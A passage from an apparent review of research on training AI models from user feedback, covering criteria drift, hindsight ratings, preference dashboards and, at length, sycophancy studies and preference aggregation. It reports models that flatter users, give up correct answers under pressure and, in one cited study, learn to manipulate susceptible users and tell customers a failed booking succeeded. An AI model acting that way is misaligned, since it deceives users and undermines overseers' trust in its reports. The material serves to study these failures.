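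Assuming that errors are random also causes trouble, because many human errors are systematic. If Ruth always forgets to include the order number, a learner that expects only random slips will conclude that she wants it left out, and further emails will make it more confident. She could tell the learner that she forgets. Her statement is also behaviour, and the perverse Ruth would make it too. But we only need to assume that she is mostly honest about her own aims for that one sentence to be more useful than a hundred more emails.

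### Standards that form during teaching

The mathematics treats R as fixed, but people often work out what they want while they teach. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) call this concept evolution in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*. For example, a teacher may change her mind about whether botanical gardens belong in a category after labelling a hundred web pages. Her labels then become inconsistent, which can harm the model trained on them. The researchers' remedy lets people sort items into groups as they label, which keeps earlier decisions in view. In a later talk, Amershi reported that people using this method labelled more consistently and preferred it to ordinary labelling.

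*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which nine developers who used language models in their work graded lists of well-known names that GPT-3.5 Turbo had picked out from tweets. A tool called EvalGen suggested criteria, wrote several automatic checks for each, and kept the checks that best matched the developer's thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades. EvalGen doesn't change the model's weights, but developers could use the same kind of grades for training.

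The developers needed criteria to grade outputs, but they discovered their criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and saw two forms of it, each in five of the nine participants. People added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later wanted only most of the items to be proper nouns.

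Participants who agreed on a criterion could still mean different things by it. All of them wanted to keep hashtags out of the results. For one participant this meant that a tweet containing "#Nike" shouldn't yield Nike at all, while another only wanted the symbol removed. EvalGen gave both of them the same check for the symbol, which suited only the second. One of the nine participants said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

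Most participants were working on a task the researchers had given them. Ruth has written to suppliers for years and may have firmer standards than they do, so the study shows that drift happens but not how common it is.

### Is a changing standard a fault?

Drift in a user's standards can make training harder. If Ruth accepts casual greetings in March and rejects them in June, the pooled data contains both judgments, and the model may learn a compromise that she never wanted. But her June standard may be the better one. Interacting with a model can improve the user's understanding of what to teach it, as well as the model itself. A developer who graded some outputs before choosing criteria discovered rules that the prompt didn't contain, and the cellist who trained Wekinator learned something about her own bowing.

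The two forms of drift probably need different treatment. When someone adds a criterion after seeing a new kind of mistake, she has usually learned something about what she wants. A looser criterion is harder to interpret, because the participants who went from "all" to "most" may have realised that their first rule was too strict, or they may have got used to what GPT-3.5 could manage. In the second case, training on the looser standard would preserve the model's weakness. Showing people the same outputs next to better ones might reveal which had happened, but Shankar and colleagues didn't test this.

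Pressing people to be consistent won't solve the problem. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed acceptable, to match earlier grades. Those labels were consistent but wrong, which is a reason to be cautious about judging labels by their consistency. It seems better to let people revisit old judgements, as several participants were glad to do, and to treat recent feedback as provisional. *Agile Deliberation* (2025), a system for teaching visual categories, takes this approach. Its prompts describe the teacher as still working on her definition and instruct the language model not to generalise far beyond her feedback.

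### Rating advice before the outcome is known

A person with settled standards can still give misleading feedback if she gives it too early. Someone who rates advice on the spot has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences her prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied this with a shopping chatbot. A customer needs a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot has the specifications of the three televisions. If it says that the first one has 8K, she will probably be pleased, whether or not it's true. Here the person giving feedback lacks facts that the model has, whereas the clinicians who edited AI-drafted notes knew things that the model didn't.

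Their method postpones the rating until the customer has made her choice and a language model has simulated what happens next (the television turns out to be 4K, for instance). A rater then compares two such episodes. The simulation doesn't depend on how the chatbot described the product, so the chatbot can't get a better rating by making the outcome sound better than it is, though the simulation may sometimes be wrong.

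Llama 3.1 70B, a large open model, simulated the customers, their ratings and the outcomes, and supplied 10,000 comparisons for training, with no people involved. Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to try two versions of the smaller Llama 3 8B, one trained on immediate ratings and one on ratings given with hindsight. Each participant received a requirement, asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then found out whether their product met the requirement and had the option of returning it, and all participants gave a second rating.

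| Result with real participants | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. The score for a suitable product is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $500 when the cheapest suitable television costs $400 scores 0.8. People who used the first chatbot scored below 0 on average, so they would have done better to buy nothing.

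The first row matters most for interactive training because it shows that people liked the two chatbots about equally at the end of the conversation, so more ratings of that kind would not have exposed the worse one. Kongsilp's simulated customers also didn't know the outcome, and this experiment shows the same problem in real people. People also approve of some bad answers because those answers flatter them, but asking for ratings after the outcome is known can at least remove the problem of ignorance.

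A television's resolution is an easy outcome to simulate, though, and the participants were buying imaginary products to meet requirements someone else had set. Whether a bluff damages Ruth's relationship with Tom may depend on months of events, and Liang and colleagues accept that their simple simulation may not be enough for such cases. Hindsight also shows only whether the product met the requirement, but a customer may discover after a week that she never needed 8K.

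### Which examples should people give?

Even when the aim is clear, people may not know which examples would help the learner. In *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations*, Hou and colleagues (2025) had the robot choose the starting positions for some demonstrations. Twenty-six people used a joystick to teach a simulated robot arm to push a cube past an obstacle to a target. Each gave ten demonstrations from starting positions they chose, then ten from positions the robot requested, then ten more from positions they chose. For half of the participants, the robot first requested positions close to the target, then gradually more distant ones. For the others, it requested positions where it was most uncertain.

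The gradual requests were easier to fulfil. The typical participant who received them had 5 failed attempts, compared with 11 in the other group, and needed less than half the time, although demonstrations that start near the target are shorter anyway. Eight of the 13 people in the gradual group noticed the progression from easy to hard, and seven said they used it when they next chose for themselves. In the other group, only one person worked out that the robot's requests were for positions where its confidence was low.

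After the last round, the median success rate was 90% for robots in the first group and 0% in the second. This gap exaggerates the difference in teaching, because each group's demonstrations went to a different learning algorithm, and the first group's algorithm also did much better in tests without these participants. The change between people's first and last self-chosen demonstrations is a fairer measure. The median gain was 15 percentage points in the first group and zero in the second, though better teaching is hard to detect when the algorithm rarely succeeds. Hou and colleagues had also fixed the goal in advance, so their participants learned to demonstrate better but didn't have to decide what they wanted.

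### Comparing many behaviours at once

People who train a robot through preferences usually compare two clips at a time, chosen by software. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a dashboard that shows all the robot's recent movements in a circular chart, with similar ones side by side. The user picks two groups, removes any clips that don't belong, and says which group is closer to what she wants. If the groups contain five and eight clips, the software records eight preference pairs. When it recorded every possible pair instead, which would be 40 in this example, the robot often got stuck with a mediocre strategy.

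The overview helps because the most obvious comparisons can teach the robot the wrong behaviour. If a user who wants it to walk only ranks standing above lying on the ground, it learns to stand still. She also has to find less obvious pairs, such as crawling forward and lying still.

In a news item, *Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training*, the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence says that robots performed "up to 60% better" with the dashboard. That figure comes from a test in which ten people, all with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning, spent 21 minutes with each tool teaching a simulated robot to hop forward. The average reward was 61% higher with the dashboard (1,043) than with ordinary pairs (648), so the figure is an average gain, not a maximum. The difference was not statistically significant with so few people, although the dashboard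 produced the better robot in seven of the ten cases.

The paper's headline figure of 69% comes from simulated users on six tasks, after adjusting for the tasks' different reward scales. The unadjusted gains ranged from about 1% on the two easiest tasks to more than a sixfold increase for a walking robot. The simulated users chose their comparisons by looking at the true rewards, which a real user has to judge by eye.

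With the dashboard, the ten experts gave 87% more preferences in the same time, and a slightly smaller share were wrong (10.8% compared with 12.8%). Much of the benefit may come from the extra preferences, since the dashboard's lead was no longer statistically significant when Kompatscher and colleagues limited simulated users of both tools to the same number. Participants found the dashboard more useful but harder to use, and one of the most successful said it was more mentally demanding.

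The experts were told what to prefer, so their errors could be counted. The researchers came closest to testing people's own aims in demonstrations where they taught one robot to do the splits and another to do a double backflip, which took 34 minutes. Nobody had written a reward for either movement. The chart works best with fewer than 200 behaviours. A short clip takes only a moment to judge, but Ruth would need far longer to compare groups of emails.

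### Splitting a large aim into small questions

A model can also ask people what they want before it starts work, as Terry and colleagues propose. But someone who asks for a website in one sentence may be unable to answer technical questions about it or check the finished code. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) describe a system that breaks the request into a tree of small decisions. For each decision, the user chooses between options, ranks them, or answers "don't care" or "don't know". The system summarises the answers, uses them to revise the remaining questions, and then writes a document setting out what the website should do. When one user didn't know how the site should check reviews, the system asked instead whether openness or safety mattered more.

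The main test used 37 simulated users. Each was a language model with a hidden description of a real website and instructions to behave like a non-expert. Another model judged what share of the hidden requirements the final document met.

| Model writing the document | Coding agent, no questions | Open-ended conversation | Small decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
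| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The paper's headline improvement of 54% compares the last two figures for Gemini. The gain over Gemini's coding agent, which asked no questions, was 19%, and the equivalent gain for Claude was under 4%. Open-ended conversation did worse than no questions for two of the three models. In a separate test on the site's core functions, simpler questions raised the score by 4.7 points and using earlier answers to revise later questions added another 11.7, so how the system uses the answers seems to matter more than how it words the questions.

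Only one real person tried the system, on ten cases, working from requirements supplied by the researchers. The documents got closer to those requirements as the person made more decisions, but this test didn't compare the system with another method. Zhou and colleagues also had a coding agent build websites from the documents and compared them with sites built without any questions. A language model scored the sites built from the documents nearly twice as high, at 0.656 against 0.338, while human judges scored them only 0.520 against 0.453. The human judges scored only the sites that ran successfully, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the gap is a reason to be careful with the table, where a language model did all the judging.

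Zhou and colleagues then trained a smaller model to ask better questions. With only a penalty for each "don't care" from a simulated user, the average score rose from 0.527 to 0.536. Adding rewards from an evaluator with access to the hidden requirements raised it to 0.559. Ordinary users could provide the "don't care" signal, which makes it attractive, but a model could also avoid the penalty by asking only questions that everyone has an opinion about.

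Criteria drift could be a problem for this approach. The user answers dozens of questions before she has seen a website, while the developers Shankar and colleagues studied discovered what they wanted by looking at outputs. Zhou and colleagues also warn that an early misunderstanding can grow as the system builds on it. Some of the questions might work better if the user saw a rough first version before answering them.

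Kim, He and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations*, let people see what the system had learned and then correct it. Their 20 participants, none of them programmers, wore mixed-reality headsets and taught football tactics by acting out a move while explaining it. In the paper's running example, a player draws a defender to one side, passes to a teammate if the defender follows, and shoots if he doesn't. The action alone would show a pass or a shot, and the explanation adds when to choose each.

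The system turns the lesson into a program, displays it as a flow diagram, and acts it out with a spoken commentary. The teacher can then object by talking and demonstrating, as she did when teaching. The participants brought the programs closer to what they meant and found the system easy to use. They had to explain as well as demonstrate, which is more work than deleting a paragraph, but they could see a wrong condition in action and say what was wrong with it.

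## Does user feedback teach models to flatter?

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users or agreed with them when it should have corrected them. It validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

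OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Ruth asks whether a furious email to Tom is fair. The primary signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points above the frank one. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.9 and the thumbs signal 0.1, the frank answer leads by 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7. With the same scores but weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2.

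OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, but none of the tests required for a launch tracked sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers and patterns of use, so, as with Meta's hearts, they partly repeated the signal the model had just trained on. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' reactions and later said this was "the wrong call".

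By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The later account added that behaviour problems could now block a launch even when A/B results were good. OpenAI also said it would test for sycophancy before each release, take testers' impressions more seriously, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

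This is the best-known case of user feedback apparently making a model flatter people, but it isn't a clean experiment because several things changed at once. OpenAI says only that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings "likely" amplified the shift.

### Several behaviours under one name

Researchers measure sycophancy in different ways, and the results don't always correlate. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) instructed GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy before agreement, to be supportive and gentle, or to agree even at the expense of the facts. They also tested it without any of these instructions.

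| Measure | Objective | No instructions | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers after repeated pressure from a user | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Replies that emotionally validate the user | 50.1% | 78.4% | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| Replies that accept the user's framing | 20.3% | 50.5% | 58.8% | 71.6% |
| Conflicts in which it absolves both sides | 19.4% | 24.6% | 40.7% | 62.7% |

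The two sycophantic versions validated users equally often, but the stronger one was far more likely to drop a correct answer. On a general knowledge test without any pressure, all four versions scored 53% or 54%, so the instructions hadn't changed the model's knowledge.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) has people rate a chatbot for uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Highly sycophantic bots scored more than two standard deviations above the others on uncritical agreement, but only about half a standard deviation above on excitement. A cheerful tone is therefore a weak sign of sycophancy. The chatbot that Meta trained on heart reactions became more cheerful, but that alone doesn't show that it agreed with people when it shouldn't have.

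Agreement can also be correct. If Ruth says that Tom missed his deadline and he did, a model that agrees isn't flattering her. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), therefore used a language model to assess the user's claim as well as the response. The study counted only inappropriate agreement, where the response accepts a claim that it should have corrected or qualified. On 299 examples, this automatic grader matched the majority of three human labellers 92% of the time.

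### What people rate highly

Naveed and Fain also had 200 people each discuss topics such as the four-day working week with one of the four versions. Participants gave the objective version 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the strongly sycophantic one 4.47. Satisfaction was also lower with the objective version (3.76) than with the model that had no special instructions (4.41). However, the two sycophantic versions got no better ratings than the model without special instructions, which already agreed with users often.

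Training on ratings like these would make an objective model more like the ordinary one, but it is less clear that it would push the ordinary model further in the same direction. It also might not discourage frankness itself, because the objective instructions probably changed the model's tone as well as its opinions, and Naveed and Fain can't separate the effects of the two.

Another 198 people used the same four versions for advice on emails they had written, including a complaint to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones. The final emails were about equally good whichever version people used. The emails were short and fairly easy, so the study might have missed a difference that would matter in harder work.

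### How training could enlarge a bias

According to the standard account, people prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model learns this preference, and training then amplifies it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when each step happens. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

Take a request x in which the user expresses a false belief. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. As in the derivation of direct preference optimisation (DPO), ideal training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is its reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Agreement with the false belief becomes more common exactly when

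Cov(A, e^(r/β)) > 0,

where the covariance is over the answers the model gave before this training. In words, sycophancy grows if agreeing answers are over-represented among the ones that the reward model scores highly. When training is gentle (β is large), the condition is simply that agreeing answers earn a higher reward on average than correcting ones:

average r when A = 1 > average r when A = 0.

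Suppose a model endorses Ruth's mistake 30% of the time, and the reward is always 1 for endorsing it and 0.5 for correcting it. With β = 0.5, the two weights are e² ≈ 7.4 and e¹ ≈ 2.7, and the rate of agreement rises to

0.3 × 7.4 / (0.3 × 7.4 + 0.7 × 2.7) ≈ 54%.

With β = 0.25, which lets the model move further from its starting point, the rate of endorsing the mistake rises to 76%. The result also depends on the starting rate, so a model that endorsed the mistake only 1% of the time would reach just 2.7% with β = 0.5. Strong training can also reverse the effect, because e^(r/β) gives so much weight to the highest scores that a few exceptional answers can outweigh the averages.

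The reward gap comes from comparisons between one agreeing and one correcting answer. Shapira and colleagues summarise the bias in them as

B(x) = average of log [ P(agreeing answer preferred) / P(correcting answer preferred) ].

If the reward model fits people's choices perfectly, agreeing answers earn the higher average reward exactly when B is positive. B can be negative even when most people prefer the agreeing answer in most pairs. Suppose 55% of people prefer the agreeing answer in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% do in the tenth. The nine pairs contribute 0.2 each and the tenth contributes −2.9, so B is about −0.11 and correcting answers earn the higher average reward.

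People might prefer an agreeing answer because it feels supportive, or because they share the mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the request also judges the answers, since her own misconception then affects her judgment. They haven't tested this, but it matters for approval buttons because ChatGPT users who press thumbs-up are judging answers to their own requests, while InstructGPT's contractors often judged answers to other people's.

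To see whether real reward models have this bias, they took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Endorsing the error earned a higher average score than correcting it on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

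They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers increased, the chosen answer was sycophantic more often on the first group of questions and less often on the second. This supports the mechanism, but it also shows that reward models often discourage sycophancy.

They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising is the larger of 0 and β × log(m₁ / m₀), where m₁ and m₀ are the average values of e^(r/β) for agreeing and correcting answers. In Ruth's example, this penalty is 0.5, which equals the unfair advantage. They tested the diagnosis but not this remedy, which needs software that can recognise agreement and tell that the belief is false.

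### Models that already agreed

If preference training is the main cause, models should be much less sycophantic before it. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked this with three families of small open models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. Their three tests measure how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user argues back, how often it shares the user's opinions, and how often it flatters or indulges people who ask for advice. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

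| Test | Model | Before fine-tuning | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving way | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Giving way | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Giving way | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
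| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Advice | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

After supervised fine-tuning, every model already scored at least 92% as high as it did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest late increase, 11.7 points for OLMo on opinions, came from a final training stage that rewards answers that software can verify.

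The 92% figure slightly overstates the case, because a model that ignores the user would still agree about half the time on the opinion test. Measured from that neutral score of 50, Tülu already had most (83%) of its later sycophancy after supervised fine-tuning.

Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data, using an internal direction that had shifted the models' behaviour when strengthened or weakened. Supervised fine-tuning examples activated this direction about as strongly as preference examples did, and the models saw 7 to 43 times as many of them. In each family, the four datasets that activated it most were all for supervised fine-tuning. However, AI models that had already been through preference training wrote many of those examples, so human preferences could have influenced them earlier, at companies that don't publish their training data.

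### Preference training without people

The preference data for these open models also came largely from software. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes how OLMo's developers built theirs. In about half of the pairs, the preferred answer came from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model. GPT-4.1 judged most of the others, and GPT judges also chose Tülu's pairs. Yang and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence about preference training in these models but little evidence about feedback from people pressing a button.

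Blank and colleagues found that preference training had a large effect on OLMo. They asked it factual questions that it could answer correctly, objected in one of eleven ways, and counted how often it switched to a wrong answer. The rate rose from 12% after supervised fine-tuning to 32% after preference training. Yang and colleagues measured a rise of only 3.3 percentage points for the same step. Their simulated users made increasingly forceful arguments, and OLMo already yielded to them about 60% of the time, so the test may have missed a larger increase in how often it yields to simple objections.

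The preferred answers in OLMo's data weren't noticeably sycophantic, as a language model detected agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of them and 6.4% of the rejected ones. But the large model that wrote many of the preferred answers gave way to objections 22.5 times as often as the small model that wrote the rejected ones. DPO trains a model to write more like the large model and less like the small one, and the trained model seems to pick up the tendency to give way along with the better quality. Across 15 training runs with different pairs of models writing the answers, the log of the ratio between the pair's rates of giving way explained about three-quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate.

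When Blank and colleagues trained only on the pairs from the large and small models, OLMo's rate of giving way reached 35%. When they swapped the labels so that the small model's answers were preferred, it fell to 0.6%. Removing the 60,000 pairs that looked most responsible made little difference, so a small set of bad examples did not cause the effect. Preference training had made Tülu, whose pairs came from a mixture of models, slightly less likely to give way, but its rate more than doubled when they trained it on pairs from the same large and small models. Preference training can therefore make a model sycophantic even if nobody preferred a sycophantic answer.

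### Deferring and backing down

In October 2026, Yao, Parihar and colleagues offered an explanation for why studies disagree about where sycophancy starts, in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They tested 13 model versions from five families on multiple-choice questions, and distinguished deferring to a claim that comes with the question from backing down when a user objects to an answer.

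They also distinguished how far a user's claim shifts a model towards another answer from how large a lead its original answer had. Suppose the right answer leads a wrong one by 3 in log-odds, and "I think the answer is B" shifts the model by 2 towards the wrong one. The model keeps its answer, but it would have switched if the lead had been only 1. Fine-tuning and preference training together made these leads roughly 2 to 20 times larger, without a matching improvement in accuracy. After this training, a model may therefore switch less often than before, even though a user's claim shifts it just as far.

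Deference was present before any fine-tuning. Every model already gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is nearly always wrong, and later training mostly kept that order. Before fine-tuning, though, the models mostly kept their answers when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Every later version gave up correct answers more often. Tülu did this most after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training reduced it. OLMo 2, an earlier model than the one in the other studies, did it more after every stage.

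When the user named a wrong option in a follow-up message, the trained models switched to it on 61–100% of the questions they had answered correctly. When the same sentence came before the question, the figure was 12–52%. Most of the models gave up firmly held answers almost as readily as doubtful ones, so they seem to have been complying with the user more than reconsidering the evidence.

This explains much of the dispute, since some earlier studies tested deference and others tested backing down. It doesn't explain all of it, because Yang and colleagues found that models often gave way even before fine-tuning. However, their simulated users offered reasons and citations, rather than just asking "Are you sure?" Yao and colleagues' main experiments also used models with only 7 or 8 billion weights, which answered with a single letter.

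### Public datasets and approval buttons

None of this shows what people themselves prefer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three public datasets in which people had chosen between answers. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, paid workers picked the more helpful answer. Chatbot Arena collects votes from members of the public who try two models at once. Community Alignment drew its annotators from five countries.

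The gap in the table is the share of comparisons where the preferred answer was more agreeable than the alternative, minus the share where it was less agreeable. The last two columns give the gap for valid factual claims and for invalid claims about morals or relationships.

| Dataset | More agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap, in points | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
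| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

People slightly preferred agreement overall, and much of that preference concerned claims that deserved agreement. A reward model trained on many valid claims could still learn to reward agreement in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't train any models on the datasets.

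Chatbot Arena's 23.4 points stand out. Of the three sources, Arena is the most like an approval button, because its voters ask their own questions and vote for whichever answer they like. The figure fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about people who judge answers to their own requests, but it covers only one kind of claim. Arena voters showed a smaller preference for agreement on most other kinds.

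An approval button also differs from these datasets in ways that could reward flattery more. A voter sees two answers side by side, so a frank answer can make the other's flattery easier to notice, but a ChatGPT user rates a single answer. Few people press the button, and those who do may be the most pleased or annoyed. Public datasets are also fixed, whereas if developers keep training on button feedback, each version of the model influences the feedback that shapes the next.

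Companies have a commercial reason to use such signals anyway. Han and colleagues found that people who gave Meta's chatbot more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using it in their second week. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of answers with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of staying.

The two kinds of evidence are compatible. In the open models, much of the sycophancy was present before preference training, and the later increases did not depend on anyone liking flattery. A live approval signal can still add more, as OpenAI thinks happened with GPT-4o, particularly if it displaces a reward that was discouraging flattery. Neither OpenAI nor Meta has reported how often its model wrongly agreed with users when trained with the signal and when trained without it, so the size of the effect is unknown.

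Developers can also introduce a bias towards agreement through the instructions they give to AI judges. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 admirable qualities that a judge was likely to confuse with agreement, such as supportiveness, and asked Claude to write scoring rules for each. The rules for "social harmony" rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong. The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model, some with rules that favoured one of these qualities and others with rules that favoured its opposite. The first group agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time and the second 36.9%, compared with 37.9% for a copy trained with a neutral judge. The effect was modest but was in the same direction for all 20 qualities, whereas the direction varied for 20 qualities chosen at random.

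### When the model knows who is asking

A stored note about a user can affect how much an assistant agrees with them, even if nobody trains it on their feedback. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on about 3,300 messages from invented users, with each message designed to tempt the model into agreeing. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. It rose in every model, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini.

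A profile of someone else had little effect, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the increase. A long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced inappropriate agreement. When that conversation came between the user's profile and the message, the increase over having no personal context shrank to 2.4 points. Even without a profile, long personal conversations raised the rate by about 2 points, whether they were the user's own or another user's.

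The messages also varied in how open the user seemed to disagreement. Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed unreceptive and 14% of those from users who seemed open.

The users were synthetic and the messages were deliberately tempting, so these figures don't show how often the problem occurs in practice. They do suggest that, as a precaution, software could leave out Ruth's profile when she asks whether a contract allows a refund, and include it when she wants an email in her own style. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI also reported that it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad increase.

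### Users who reward the wrong answer

A model that flatters only some users can look fine on average. Months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small Llama models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Some of these users gave a thumbs-up to answers that were bad for them. The models learned to encourage harmful choices, and a booking assistant learned to tell customers that a failed booking had gone through.

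In one setting, only 2% of the users were susceptible in this way. The model still learned to identify them from information about them, and treated them badly while giving everyone else proper advice. An average over all users would hardly show this, because misbehaving with every susceptible user would raise the overall rate by at most 2 percentage points. The trained models often did no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

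Williams and colleagues tried adding ordinary safety training and, separately, using another model to filter out bad conversations. Both helped in some settings, but in others they left the model with subtler ways of earning approval. The experiments made the problem behaviour easier to learn than it would be in a real product, because the susceptible users came with background descriptions that hinted at how easily they could be persuaded. Real users don't come with such descriptions, although an assistant that stores notes about them may gradually collect similar clues.

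## Whose preferences does a model learn when users disagree?

Suppose Ruth's company gives 100 employees the same assistant, and the assistant's developers pool everyone's feedback. The assistant can answer a common request with A or B. Sixty employees slightly prefer A, valuing it at 1 and B at 0. The other 40 strongly prefer B, valuing it at 10 and A at 0.

If everyone picks the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of comparisons. But the average values favour B:

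- A: (60 × 1 + 40 × 0) / 100 = 0.6
- B: (60 × 0 + 40 × 10) / 100 = 4.0

If 60 of 100 people prefer answer A and 40 prefer answer B, a standard reward model scores A above B by log(60/40), or about 0.41. Reinforcement learning can turn this small gap into almost uniform behaviour. If the assistant starts out giving each answer half of the time, ideal training with β = 0.1 raises A's share to 98%. The reward model would learn the same gap from 100 people who all slightly preferred A but picked B by mistake 40% of the time, so its scores don't show whether people disagreed or made mistakes.

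*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects feedback but isn't an input to the reward model. In its example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Training therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less, which benefits most users slightly but does much greater harm to the students who need the money.

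If people rated both answers on a common scale, a model fitted to the average rating would choose B. But nobody can check whether one person's 10 means the same as another's, and people can exaggerate their ratings to get the answer they prefer. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Comparisons can show something about how strongly people feel if people choose less consistently when they care less. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume that each person's choices follow the formula that reward models use. Under that assumption, the 60 people, who value A one point higher, would choose it only 73% of the time, the 40 would almost always choose B, and B would win 56% of comparisons. But A would win again if the 60 chose it more than about 83% of the time. Gölz and colleagues prove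 that no method can guarantee the best average value from one comparison per user.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that with only one comparison from each person, developers can't tell whether everyone is indifferent or the group is split evenly between strong, opposing views. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons from each person are enough to tell these cases apart, because they show which preferences the same person holds.

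### Borda count

With only two answers, pooled comparisons favour the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when there are more, standard preference learning ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average probability that a person prefers it to another answer from the set. At the end of ideal training, the average win rate that the learned scores predict for each answer equals its actual average win rate, which is its Borda count. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores must put the answers in the same order as the Borda counts.

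Suppose 55 people rank three answers A, B, C, and 45 rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Average win rate (Borda) | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 2 |
| B | 72.5% | 1 |
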